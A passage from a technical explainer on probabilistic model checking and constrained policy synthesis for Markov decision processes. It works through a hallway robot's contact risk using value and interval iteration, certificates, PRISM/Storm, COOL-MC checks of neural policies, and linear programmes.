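Besides saving time, the graph search can identify the correct solution when an equation has more than one. If the person never leaves, the equation for the robot that always waits is c = c, which every number satisfies. The search shows that this robot can never reach "contact", so c is 0. Some formulas can be proved by the search alone. In the original hallway, the always-waiting robot's trip ends with probability 1 whether the person leaves with probability 0.5 or 0.01 at each step, so a designer can prove P≥1 [F (delivered ∨ contact)] without accurately estimating how likely the person is to leave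 at each step.

A formula with a deadline of k steps needs only k rounds of averaging. For the robot that always waits, the probability of delivery is 0 within one step, 0.495 within two and 0.7425 within three.

An LTL formula can require the checker to keep track of what has already happened on a run. The checker translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along the run and records progress, and then pairs the model's states with the automaton's. For "deliver the drink and then return to the charger", the automaton records whether the robot has done neither, only the first or both, so the model grows at most threefold. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the computation needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though only polynomially with the size of the MDP. If the formula doesn't nest temporal operators, the computation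 grows only linearly with its length.

### Every policy or some policy?

The checker can also leave the policy open and compute the lowest and highest risks that any policy can have. It writes the same equations, but in each state it takes the action with the lowest or highest value:

lowest risk = min(0.1, 0.005 + 0.5 × lowest risk), which gives 0.01;

highest risk = max(0.1, 0.005 + 0.5 × highest risk), which gives 0.1.

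Every policy's risk falls within this range, even if the policy has memory or chooses actions at random. Every policy satisfies an upper bound on risk if the highest risk is within the bound, and at least one policy satisfies it if the lowest risk is.

| Bound on the probability of contact | Does every policy comply? | Does some policy comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | no | yes |
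| 0.005 | no | no |

If every policy complies, the designer can leave the robot's choices to a learning algorithm or a supplier, and the side condition will still hold in the model. If only some policies comply, the designer has to use one of them. With the bound of 0.05, a "yes" in the last column does not prove that the robot that always passes complies.

Two requirements can each have a "yes" in that column even if no single policy meets both, since a different policy may meet each one.

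### Stopping too early

A model with a million states can produce a million equations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list several ways to solve them, including linear programming, but report that most tools use value iteration because it handles large models best. Value iteration starts with the value 1 for "contact" and 0 for every other state. Each round replaces each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of contact within k steps. For the robot that always waits, the value of "occupied" is 0, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.00875 after one, two, three and four rounds.

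These values approach 0.01 but never reach it, so the checker always stops at a value slightly too low. If the bound were 0.009 and the checker stopped after four rounds, it would approve a robot that violates the bound. An underestimate is dangerous when the side condition limits the probability of a harm, but when the condition sets a minimum probability of success, it can only make the checker too strict.

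Value iteration can stop too early under the usual rule, which is to stop when the values barely change from one round to the next. Suppose a sleeping dog blocks the hallway, each step lasts one second, and the dog gets up with probability 0.00005 per step, which takes about five and a half hours on average. A robot that waits for the dog to leave and then takes GO still has a contact risk of 0.01. But in the second round of value iteration, the value in "occupied" rises from 0 to only 0.0000005. A checker that stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001 will stop there and report a risk 20,000 times too low.

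Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the error can be arbitrarily large however small the threshold is. Volk and colleagues show the effect of a loose threshold on their board game. With Storm's default precision of 10⁻⁶, the players' best chance of winning is 0.6314. With a precision of 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815, so a requirement that the chance be at least 0.6 would appear to fail.

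### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration fixes this by running a second calculation that approaches the true probability from above. Its values start at 1 in every state except those where the graph search has found a probability of 0. The true probability always lies between the lower and upper values. For the robot that always waits, the values in the state "occupied" are as follows.

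| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.0075 | 0.2575 |
| 4 | 0.00875 | 0.13375 |
| 5 | 0.009375 | 0.071875 |
| 6 | 0.0096875 | 0.0409375 |

After six rounds, the upper value is below 0.05, which proves that the robot complies. Until then, the result is inconclusive. With the sleeping dog, the upper value would stay near 1 for thousands of rounds, so the checker would keep running instead of giving a wrong answer.

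The two values may never meet if a policy can stay in some part of the model forever. Suppose the person never leaves, and the checker is computing the highest risk over all policies. The correct answer is 0.1, the risk of passing. But WAIT leads back to "occupied", so the upper value there is max(0.1, 1) = 1 in every round. The checker therefore first finds each group of states in which a policy can remain forever. When computing the highest risk, it merges each group into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out. Here only PASS is left, so the upper value falls to 0.1.

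Rounding is another source of error, because computers store most decimals only approximately. A careful implementation rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, so rounding can widen the interval but never exclude the true probability. Kohlen and colleagues wrote such an implementation and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their proof extends from the definition of an MDP to the low-level code. It guarantees that the two values are true bounds, but not that they will come close together, although they did in all of the tests. The tests used 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states. Excluding the time to build the models, every run took less than ten minutes, and the proven code was about as fast as unproven versions.

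### Exact answers and certificates

Interval iteration can't determine whether a policy complies when its probability exactly equals the bound. For P≤0.01 [F contact] and the robot that always waits, the lower value stays below 0.01 and the upper value stays above it, however long the iteration runs. Exact arithmetic, which uses fractions instead of rounded decimals, gives a probability of 1/100, so the robot complies.

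Exact arithmetic works well with policy iteration, which solves the equations for one policy and then looks for better actions. To find the lowest risk in the hallway, the checker might start with the policy of always passing, which has a risk of 0.1. Waiting once before passing would reduce the risk to 0.055, so the checker switches to WAIT and solves the equations again, which gives 0.01. Passing is now worse, so the search ends. In large models, however, the fractions can become very long.

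Even a sound method can be implemented incorrectly. Kohlen and colleagues mention that published pseudocode for a different sound method left out a detail, an omission that affected only one of the 78 models in a standard collection. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk by having the checker produce a certificate with its answer. A much simpler program can then verify the certificate, so users don't have to trust the original checker.

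A certificate for an upper bound contains one number for each state. It is valid if no number rises when each is replaced by the weighted average of its successors' numbers, with "contact" fixed at 1. To prove that the always-waiting robot's risk is at most 0.05, the certificate can give 0.05 for "occupied", 0.01 for "clear", 0 for "delivered" and 1 for "contact". The average for "occupied" is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.03,

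which is below 0.05, and the other numbers stay the same.

This test is enough, by induction on the number of steps. The risk of contact within zero steps is 1 in "contact" and 0 elsewhere, so it is at or below the certificate's number in every state. If the risk within k steps is at or below these numbers, averaging keeps the risk within k + 1 steps at or below them too. The certificate's numbers therefore bound the risk however many steps the trip takes. To bound the risk for every policy at once, the test uses the action with the highest average in each state.

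Reversing this test isn't enough to certify a lower bound. If the person never leaves and the robot always waits, "occupied" leads only to itself, so a claimed risk of 0.3 there stays at 0.3 when averaged over the next step. The claim passes the reversed test even though the true risk is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues add a rank to each state, which limits how many steps away contact can be. In the original hallway, "contact" has rank 0, "clear" rank 1 and "occupied" rank 2. If the person never leaves, "occupied" would need a rank higher than its own, so it has no finite rank and can't have a positive lower bound.

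Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and obtained valid ones for 396 of 447 test problems, using exact policy iteration, a version of interval iteration, or both. The certificates also helped them find bugs in their own code. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million. They also built a separate certificate checker and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. It usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Neither program proves that Storm has built the right MDP from the designer's description, so if Storm misreads the description, it could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

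*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates that cover several requirements at once, including any that LTL can express.

### PRISM and Storm

Designers seldom write out the equations or even the full table of states. They describe the model in a short text, most often in PRISM's language, which Storm also reads. The whole hallway takes a few lines:

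```
mdp
module hallway
  // 0 occupied, 1 clear, 2 delivered, 3 contact
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [PASS] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [WAIT] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [GO]   s=1 -> 0.99:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [END]  s>1 -> true;
endmodule
label "contact" = s=3;
```

Each line that begins with square brackets specifies an action, the states where it is available, and its possible outcomes. The query `Pmin=? [F "contact"]` computes the lowest risk of contact over all policies, and `Pmax=? [F "contact"]` computes the highest.

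PRISM and Storm are mature, general-purpose tools. Storm is known for its speed and can be controlled from Python, which makes it easy to build into other programs. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common file format that lets the current versions, PRISM 4.10 and Storm 1.12, exchange finished models with each other and with other checkers. In one example, Storm built an 11,475-state model of an attack on Bitcoin and reduced it to 7,551 states by merging equivalent ones, all in under three seconds. A third checker, mcsta, then took 13 seconds to compute a result that Storm alone had not produced after two minutes.

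The size of model these tools can handle depends on how they store it. Checkers now usually list every state and transition in memory. Kohlen and colleagues' largest benchmarks, with up to 100 million states, ran this way on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. This method can therefore easily handle the 512,000 states of the hallway grid with a robot and two people, but not the 3.3 billion with four people.

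Symbolic storage can handle much larger models if they are regular, because its decision diagrams store repeated patterns only once. Volk and colleagues' board game has 44,954 transitions, but its diagram needs only 946 nodes. The best-known large case is a study of how two Bluetooth devices find each other. Parker (2025), in *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, reports 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. The study covered all of them and exposed flaws in a simpler hand calculation. The model for a robot among people is likely to be much less regular if the people's habits were learned from data.

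### Checking a neural network

When a neural network controls a robot, the only information the checker needs about the network is which action it chooses in each state that the robot can reach. Nobody has to interpret the network's weights, which may number in the millions and don't let a reader predict what the network will do.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that finds the network's choices by running it on each state the robot can reach. The tool starts with the initial state, runs the network on it, and adds to the chain only the states that can follow the chosen action. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear, and Storm then checks the finished chain. In the hallway, the tool runs a network that chooses WAIT in "occupied" and GO in "clear" twice, and the resulting chain is the one for the robot that always waits. The network must take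 the model's state as its input, so the method doesn't directly cover a robot that steers from camera images.

Leaving out the actions that the network doesn't choose can save a lot of memory. In one test, a robot had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP had about 1.08 million states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes. The chain induced by the network had a million states but only 29.3 million transitions. It took 52 minutes to build and less than four to check. An 11 × 11 grid also worked, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 one. The saving was larger in a taxi simulation, where the network's policy reached only 252 of the 8,576 states.

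The states also need labels before a formula can refer to them. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), COOL-MC labels hundreds of patient states automatically, applying the user's rules as it builds the model.

Some networks give a probability for each action, and the robot chooses at random according to those probabilities. COOL-MC's original method follows only the most likely action, which can give the wrong result. Suppose the robot passes with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.6. The most likely action is WAIT, so the method estimates the risk as 0.01. By the formula above, the true risk is 0.086/1.4, or about 0.061, which violates the bound of 0.05. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this method with one that builds the chain from the randomised policy. Checking the whole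 MDP would show only that the risk lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which is not enough to tell whether the policy meets the bound.

A network may also choose an action that isn't available. COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, which applies the tool to networks whose weights a language model has written. If a hallway network preferred GO in "occupied", the tool would replace it with PASS, the riskier of the two available actions. The proof applies to the network together with this rule, so the robot's software has to use the same rule.

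### What exactly has been proved?

Six rounds of interval iteration prove that, in the hallway MDP, a robot that always waits makes contact with probability between 0.0096875 and 0.0409375 when it starts from "occupied". The policy therefore satisfies P≤0.05 [F contact]. This result covers every possible trip in the model, including those on which the robot waits a hundred times, which a test would almost certainly never produce. The proof does not show that a real hallway behaves like the model.

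The numerical guarantee is part of the statement, and it matters most when the permitted risk is very small. The limit suggested earlier for scalds was P≤0.000001 [F scald]. Kohlen and colleagues stopped their program once the lower and upper values were less than 0.000001 apart. With that setting, a check of the scald limit could end with a lower value of 0.0000005 and an upper value of 0.0000014, which doesn't settle whether the policy meets the limit. The designer would then need a smaller gap, or one that is small relative to the risk itself, as Chatterjee and colleagues used.

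## How is the best policy that satisfies the side condition found?

Three of the four hallway policies comply with the bound of 0.05. The quickest of these passes with probability 0.2 and takes 2.33 steps on average, but a quicker compliant policy may still exist. If the robot passes with probability q whenever it finds the hallway occupied, the average trip takes (3 − q)/(1 + q) steps. As q rises, the average trip gets shorter, but the contact risk calculated in the previous section increases and reaches 0.05 at q = 2/7. The quickest compliant policy of this form therefore takes 19/9 steps on average, or about 2.11, compared with 3 for always waiting.

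Adjusting one number by hand works here because the robot has only one choice to make. A model with 10,000 states may have thousands of such numbers, and the equations multiply them by probabilities that are also unknown. For example, the hallway's equation for the contact risk c contains the product q × c. A change of unknowns removes these products.

### Counting visits

The new unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action over a whole trip. Call them x_P for PASS, x_W for WAIT and x_G for GO. They must balance, because the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it. It enters "occupied" once at the start and again after half of its waits, and it enters "clear" after the other half:

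x_P + x_W = 1 + 0.5 x_W

x_G = 0.5 x_W.

Every action takes one step, so the average length of a trip is x_P + x_W + x_G. One PASS in ten and one GO in a hundred end in contact, so the side condition becomes

0.1 x_P + 0.01 x_G ≤ 0.05.

The unknowns now appear only in sums, each multiplied by a fixed number. Minimising one such sum while others obey equations and limits is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that existing software solves quickly. The solution here is x_P = 4/9, x_W = 10/9 and x_G = 5/9. In each state, the policy chooses an action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. In "occupied", PASS accounts for 4/9 of the 14/9 visits, so q = 2/7 again.

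The programme also proves something that adjusting q could not. The balance equations hold for every policy, including those that remember the past, and they imply that

average steps = 3 − 2x_P and contact risk = 0.01 + 0.09x_P.

The robot can pass at most once per trip, so x_P is the share of trips on which it squeezes past somebody. With a limit of 0.05, it can do so on at most 4/9 of trips, and no policy of any kind can then average fewer than 19/9 steps.

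In a general MDP there is one balance equation for each state s at which the run can continue. If y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in s, the equation is

Σₐ y(s, a) − Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s′, a′, s) y(s′, a′) = 1 if s is the initial state, and 0 otherwise.

Each further limit on an expected quantity, such as energy used or doors opened, adds one line. This is the usual way to solve a constrained MDP. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference from operations research, and later work in computer science, such as *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), also cites it.

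*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to temporal logic. It examines whether one policy can reach several sets of target states, each with at least a given probability. The hallway problem has this form once the side condition is written as delivery with probability at least 0.95, since every trip ends in either delivery or contact. The paper proves that if the run ends at the targets, a memoryless randomised policy can match the probabilities that any given policy achieves, and a program can find it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

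Their proof has to deal with a problem that doesn't show up in the hallway example. If a robot can circle forever in some part of the model, the expected number of visits there may be infinite, and the equations no longer work. To avoid this, they first delete every state from which no target is reachable. They then show that the robot can always do at least as well with a policy that keeps some chance of reaching a target from every remaining state, which makes all the expected visit counts finite.

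### The price of the limit

As the first section found, always passing and always waiting tie when the penalty for a contact is 200/9, or about 22.2 steps. The two formulas above explain why no penalty singles out the best compliant policy. With a penalty of λ steps, the average cost of a trip is

(3 − 2x_P) + λ(0.01 + 0.09x_P),

which is a straight line in x_P. The cheapest policy is therefore at one end of the line, always passing if λ is below 200/9 and always waiting if it is above. At exactly 200/9 the line is flat and every policy costs 29/9, so the mixture with q = 2/7 is only one of many optimal policies. A program that returns any one of the optimal policies has no reason to return a compliant one.

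The number 200/9 is still useful because it is the Lagrange multiplier of the side condition, the rate at which the best time falls as the designer loosens the limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 shortens the average trip by 0.01 × 200/9, or about 0.22 steps, from 2.11 to 1.89. The designer can also calculate the best time before finding the policy. Subtracting the charge for the permitted risk, 0.05 × 200/9 = 10/9, from the cost of 29/9 leaves 19/9. The designer can use the multiplier to judge whether a limit lengthens the trip too much, and can then solve the linear programme to find how often the robot should pass.

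In larger models too, any weighted sum of the probabilities of reaching targets has a best policy that is memoryless and deterministic, which follows from the proof by Etessami and colleagues. Their smallest example has one choice among three actions. The first reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. Suppose the designer needs probabilities of at least 0.55 for goal 1 and 0.25 for goal 2. Tossing a fair coin between the first and third actions achieves this. With a weighted sum, however, the third action is best as long as goal 1 is worth between 0.6 and 5 times as much as goal 2. The designer could raise that ratio from 1 to 4.9 without changing the robot's behaviour, but above 5 the first action is best and the robot never reaches goal 2.

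A designer who hasn't settled on a limit may prefer to see the whole trade-off, called the Pareto curve. It consists of the combinations in which no quantity can improve unless another gets worse. In the hallway example, it is a straight line from 3 steps with a risk of 0.01 to 1 step with a risk of 0.1. Etessami and colleagues construct models in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two goals, so no program can always list all the corners quickly. They also prove that a program can approximate the curve to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

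### What memory adds

All policies with x_P = 4/9 have the same average time and contact risk, but they differ in how the robot treats the person in the hallway. A robot with memory could randomize once at the start of each trip, always passing on 4/9 of trips and always waiting on the rest. It could also wait once and, if the person is still there, either pass, with probability 7/9, or wait once more before passing. The table compares both policies with the memoryless mixture and with two deterministic policies.

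| What the robot does in "occupied" | Average steps | Contact risk | Delivered within three steps | Highest remaining risk while the person is still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS with probability 2/7, otherwise WAIT | 2.11 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| one draw per trip: always PASS (4/9) or always WAIT (5/9) | 2.11 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| WAIT once, then PASS with probability 7/9, or WAIT again and then PASS | 2.11 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
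| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 2.5 | 0.0325 | 0.9675 | 0.1 |
| always WAIT | 3 | 0.01 | 0.7425 | 0.01 |

If the designer adds the requirement P≥0.9 [F≤3 delivered], the memoryless mixture fails it, but the policy in the third row meets it and takes no longer on average. To find this policy with a linear programme, the designer would first add a step counter to the model, so that each look at the hallway has its own visit counts.

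A policy that uses memory but not randomness is less flexible. Until the robot passes, its history in "occupied" consists only of failed waits, so a deterministic policy can only choose how many times to wait. Waiting once before passing gives a risk of 0.055, just over the limit. The quickest deterministic policy that complies is therefore to wait up to twice, which takes 0.39 more steps per trip than the optimum.

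The last column matters if the limit has to hold at every moment, as in the nested formula P≥1 [(P≤0.05 [F contact]) W contact]. The robot that waits up to twice breaks this limit (see the section on logic). The memoryless mixture keeps the risk at exactly 0.05 for as long as the person stays, so it satisfies the nested formula too. It is also the fastest policy that satisfies the formula, because no policy with an overall risk of at most 0.05 is faster.

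### Leaving somebody's risk to a draw

Under the optimal policy, the robot draws a random number to decide whether to squeeze past a person or wait. If the draw selects PASS, that person's risk is 0.1, ten times the risk if the robot waits. The figure of 0.05 is the average risk over draws.

One argument for accepting this is fairness. A draw cannot favour people for their looks or status, and everybody in the same position has the same chance. A single draw per trip is particularly even-handed. The talkers from the second section leave with probability only 0.1 at each step, so a robot that draws afresh at every step eventually passes most of them, and their contact risk is 0.082. With one draw per trip, the risk is 4/9 × 0.1 + 5/9 × 0.01 = 0.05 for both talkers and passers-by, because the risks of always passing and always waiting don't depend on how soon the person leaves. People also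 accept lotteries to share out burdens such as jury service.

The comparison with jury service is limited because somebody has to serve on a jury, whereas the robot doesn't have to squeeze past anyone with a hot drink. It could wait, which would take two more steps on average. The draw therefore shares out a risk that exists only because the designer wants a faster robot. That may be reasonable in a home where the same few people bear the risk and get their drinks sooner, but a visitor who meets the robot once benefits little from the shorter average time.

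Random behaviour is also hard to anticipate and to explain. People who live with the counting robot can learn that it waits twice before coming through, and step aside in time. They can't do this with a robot that may come through at any step. After an accident, the manufacturer of the randomised robot would have to tell the injured person that the robot didn't wait because of an unlucky random number. The outcome with the counting robot also depends on chance, since it squeezes past only people who happen to stay, but they can see it waiting and have some control over what happens.

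For a hot drink, 0.39 extra steps seems a small sacrifice for a robot that people can predict. Where the possible harm is serious, the designer can apply the limit after the draw, to every action the robot actually takes. This rules out PASS and leaves always waiting as the only compliant policy. Whether to limit the risk per trip, per moment or per action is an ethical choice for the designer, and the linear programme can solve the problem in each case.

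### Tasks with several stages

An LTL formula can require a robot to behave differently in the same place at different times. Suppose a hallway connects a kitchen to a desk, and the robot must repeatedly carry drinks from the kitchen to the desk. The formula is (G F kitchen) ∧ (G F desk). A memoryless deterministic policy always sends the robot the same way in the hallway, so the robot cannot keep visiting both the kitchen and the desk.

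The remedy is to pair the model's states with those of an automaton, as the previous section did for checking. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) uses the resulting model, called the product, to find a policy. The actions and their probabilities come from the MDP, and the automaton changes state according to the labels. "Hallway, desk next" and "hallway, kitchen next" are different states in the product, so a memoryless policy can send the robot in a different direction in each. The robot only has to keep track of its current product state to follow the policy, which gives it the memory the formula needs.

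Success on an infinite task depends on what the robot does forever, so Ding and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of sets of states. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. The program then looks for accepting end components, which are groups of product states in which the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Each group must include a state from the second set of one pair and none from the first. Once inside such a group, the robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by visiting all the group's states again and again. The remaining task is to reach one of these groups, which the linear programme can already handle. The method of Etessami and colleagues also handles several LTL formulas, each with its own bound, and its worst-case computing time grows no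 faster than for a single formula.

For such infinite tasks, a robot may need both memory and randomness. Etessami and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to a robot at a charging dock. The robot can stay at the dock or leave for a guard post from which it cannot return. The designer wants some chance that it charges forever and some chance that it guards forever. A robot that chooses at random at every step eventually leaves with probability 1, and a deterministic robot can produce only one of the two outcomes. The robot can give both outcomes a chance by tossing a coin when it first arrives at the dock, then remembering and following the result.

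Many policies may satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, so we can choose among them by minimising a cost. Ding and colleagues minimise the average cost per cycle, where a cycle ends whenever the robot completes a repeated task such as uploading data. Minimising the more familiar average cost per step could favour a robot that idles in a low-cost state and never uploads anything, even though its cost per cycle is infinite. Ding and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy only under restrictions that they describe as heavy. Otherwise, it returns a policy that satisfies the formula but may not have the lowest cost.

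*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) combines an LTL formula with discounted rewards. The method uses two sets of visit counts, one for the formula and one for the reward, and gives later visits less weight in both. Extra variables, each 0 or 1, ensure that both sets come from the same policy. The result is a mixed integer linear programme, which can take far longer to solve than an ordinary linear programme.

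The separate counts matter because discounting a side condition can hide a violation. Suppose a designer discounts everything by 10% for each step of delay. The hallway robot that waits once and then passes has a contact risk of 0.055, all of it after the first step, so its discounted risk is 0.9 × 0.055 = 0.0495. That figure is within the limit, so the program would accept a robot whose actual risk exceeds it.

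### How hard is it with nested bounds?

Linear programmes count visits from a single starting state, whereas a nested PCTL formula limits the risk from every state the robot may pass through. The problem is also circular, because the states that satisfy the inner formula depend on the policy, and the designer cannot choose the policy without knowing which states the robot may enter.

Lahijanian and colleagues broke the circle by settling the inner formula first. Their program finds one policy for it, removes all other actions from the states concerned, and then optimises the outer formula with what remains. They point out that keeping every suitable inner policy is practical only for the operator X. In the hallway, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose the designer wants the greatest probability of delivering within three steps while the remaining risk stays within 0.05:

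(P≤0.05 [F contact]) U≤3 delivered.

The safest policy for the inner formula is to wait, so the method would remove PASS and report a best probability of 0.7425. A robot that sometimes passes can achieve about 0.88 without ever breaking the inner limit, so although the method returns a compliant policy here, it can miss better ones.

Ohlmann and colleagues collect the known results on how hard the problem is for different parts of PCTL. The table combines these with the LTL results above and one result for PCTL*, which contains both logics.

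| Requirement | Policies considered | Finding a compliant policy |
|---|---|---|
| several probability bounds on reaching states, or on avoiding them | all | polynomial time |
| several LTL formulas with probability bounds | all | polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formulas |
| PCTL | memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| PCTL | memoryless, randomised | in PSPACE; NP-hard even for safety formulas |
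| co-safe PCTL | all | decidable, in triply exponential time |
| safe PCTL | all | unknown whether any algorithm exists |
| PCTL with deadlines | all | undecidable |
| PCTL* | memory fixed in advance | decidable |

If a problem is NP-complete, a program can check a proposed policy quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model. A model with 20 states and two actions in each state has 2²⁰, or about a million, memoryless deterministic policies. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but may take a very long time. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

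Sources disagree about whether the problem is decidable for PCTL without deadlines when the robot may remember its whole past. Ohlmann and colleagues call it undecidable in their introduction, but their table lists it as unknown and gives undecidability only for slightly larger logics, such as the one with operators like U≤k. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2018) states that the problem is undecidable even for PCTL. Either way, a designer should not expect a general algorithm.

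Baumgartner and colleagues limit the policy instead of the logic. The designer decides in advance what the robot remembers, for example the last ten states, so only the action probabilities remain to be found. Their algorithm works through the formula along the possible runs and produces a system of equations and inequalities whose solutions are the compliant policies. They prove that the algorithm always terminates, that every policy it finds complies, and that it finds one if one exists with that memory. In a room with a thermostat, for example, it can handle the requirement that, with probability at least 0.8, whenever the temperature exceeds 30°, there is at least a 0.5 chance that it will eventually stay below 24°. The equations can again contain products of unknowns, like q × c in the hallway, so solving them may be slow. Baumgartner and colleagues had not yet implemented the method,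 so it is unclear how large a model it could handle.

### Promises that each state passes on

Ohlmann and colleagues limit the logic instead. They replace a condition on the whole future with conditions on single steps. To do this, they enlarge the model so that each state includes extra numbers. For every path formula in the requirement, one number sets the minimum probability with which the formula must hold from that state on. For every state formula, another number is 1 if the formula is supposed to hold in that state. When the robot chooses an action, it also chooses these numbers for each state that may come next.

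Two conditions keep the promises honest. State compatibility requires the marks to agree with the labels and the numbers, so that a state marked as satisfying P≥0.95 [G ¬contact] has to promise at least 0.95 for G ¬contact. Path compatibility requires each promise to be at most the average of the next states' promises, weighted by how likely each state is. (A state that breaks the condition can promise only 0, and one where the goal of a W has been met may promise 1.)

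The hallway robot with q = 2/7 can promise to avoid contact with probability 0.95 in "occupied", 0.99 in "clear", 1 in "delivered" and 0 in "contact". The weighted average for "occupied" is

2/7 × 0.9 + 5/7 × (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.95,

so it meets the condition exactly. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold in every state the robot can reach, all the promises are true. The reasoning resembles the induction behind the certificates in the previous section. It works only for safety formulas. A robot could otherwise promise a delivery and pass the promise on from step to step forever.

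The method finds suitable promises with a form of value iteration that stores the best combinations found so far for each state. It begins with a promise of 1 wherever the robot can certainly keep the basic labels in order forever, and 0 elsewhere. For the unnested requirement P≥0.95 [G ¬contact], the best promise in "occupied" is 0.9 after one round, 0.945 after two and 0.9675 after three. The program then stops because 0.9675 exceeds 0.95, and the resulting policy is to wait up to twice and then pass. Every stored promise comes with a policy that keeps it, so the result is sound whenever the program stops.

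However, the program may never stop. Ohlmann and colleagues guarantee an answer only if some policy meets every threshold in the formula with some margin. For P≥0.99 [G ¬contact], the robot that always waits meets the threshold exactly, but the promises approach 0.99 without reaching it, so the program runs forever. No policy satisfies P≥0.995 [G ¬contact], but the program would run forever there too instead of reporting this, so a designer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

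The method covers a fragment called continuing PCTL, or CPCTL. It allows labels and their negations, "and", bounds of the form P≥p, and the weak until in the restricted form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂), which also covers G. It excludes "or", X and the strong until. Of the seven household requirements listed in the section on logic, CPCTL can express the limit on contact and the upright cup, and the closed door with a small change. It can't express the other four, because the two about delivery and the one about the dog need U or F, and the one about the cat needs X. A robot that stays in the kitchen satisfies all the requirements that CPCTL can express.

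The hallway's nested limit lies outside the fragment because in (P≤0.05 [F contact]) W contact, the state that ends the obligation violates the condition on the left. The nearest formula in the fragment is P≥0.95 [G P≥0.95 [G ¬contact]]. It is weaker because it lets up to 5% of trips break the inner limit. A robot that waits up to six times and then passes satisfies this formula with probability 0.959, although a person still there after the sixth wait faces a 0.1 risk of contact.

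Ohlmann and colleagues tested the program on the slippery floor mentioned earlier. A wall divides the 7 × 7 grid into a very slippery left side and a moderately slippery right side. The robot must reach a goal at the top without sliding off the unsafe edges. At every moment, it has to keep at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding those edges until it reaches the goal, and the program maximises the probability of never falling below that level. Under the best policy, the robot takes the right-hand corridor and tries to stay in the fifth column. On a second, 9 × 10 floor, where the wall has a hole, the robot follows the right side of the wall and heads back towards it after sliding away.

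The trade-off curves for these floors rise in steps, because a small change in the policy can lift a state over the 0.6 threshold and make the probability for the outer formula jump. The curve for the second floor is also not convex. In the hallway, the designer could achieve any point on the line between two policies by mixing them, but on the second floor those points may be unachievable. This is another reason why a linear programme cannot simply be used instead.

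The experiments show that the method runs on grids of up to 90 cells. The paper gives no running times and no comparison with other algorithms, because Ohlmann and colleagues know of none for the fragment. Each state may have to store many combinations of promises, and formulas with more parts make the combinations longer, so a crossing with five pedestrians could be far more demanding than a floor with one robot. The program also checks only for compliance and has no term for speed or energy, so its hallway policy takes 2.5 steps when 2.11 would be enough.

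## Can a policy that fails the check be repaired?

Designers often have a policy before they have a proof that it satisfies the formula. The robot may have learned the policy in a simulator, or its owner may have adjusted it. If the policy fails the check, computing the best compliant policy from scratch would discard whatever the old one did well, including preferences that nobody wrote into the rewards. Repair instead changes the old policy as little as possible to satisfy the formula.

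Suppose the hallway robot has learned to pass with probability q = 0.6 whenever it finds somebody in the way. It takes only 1.5 steps on average, but its contact risk is 0.0775, above the limit of 0.05.

### Solving for the smallest change

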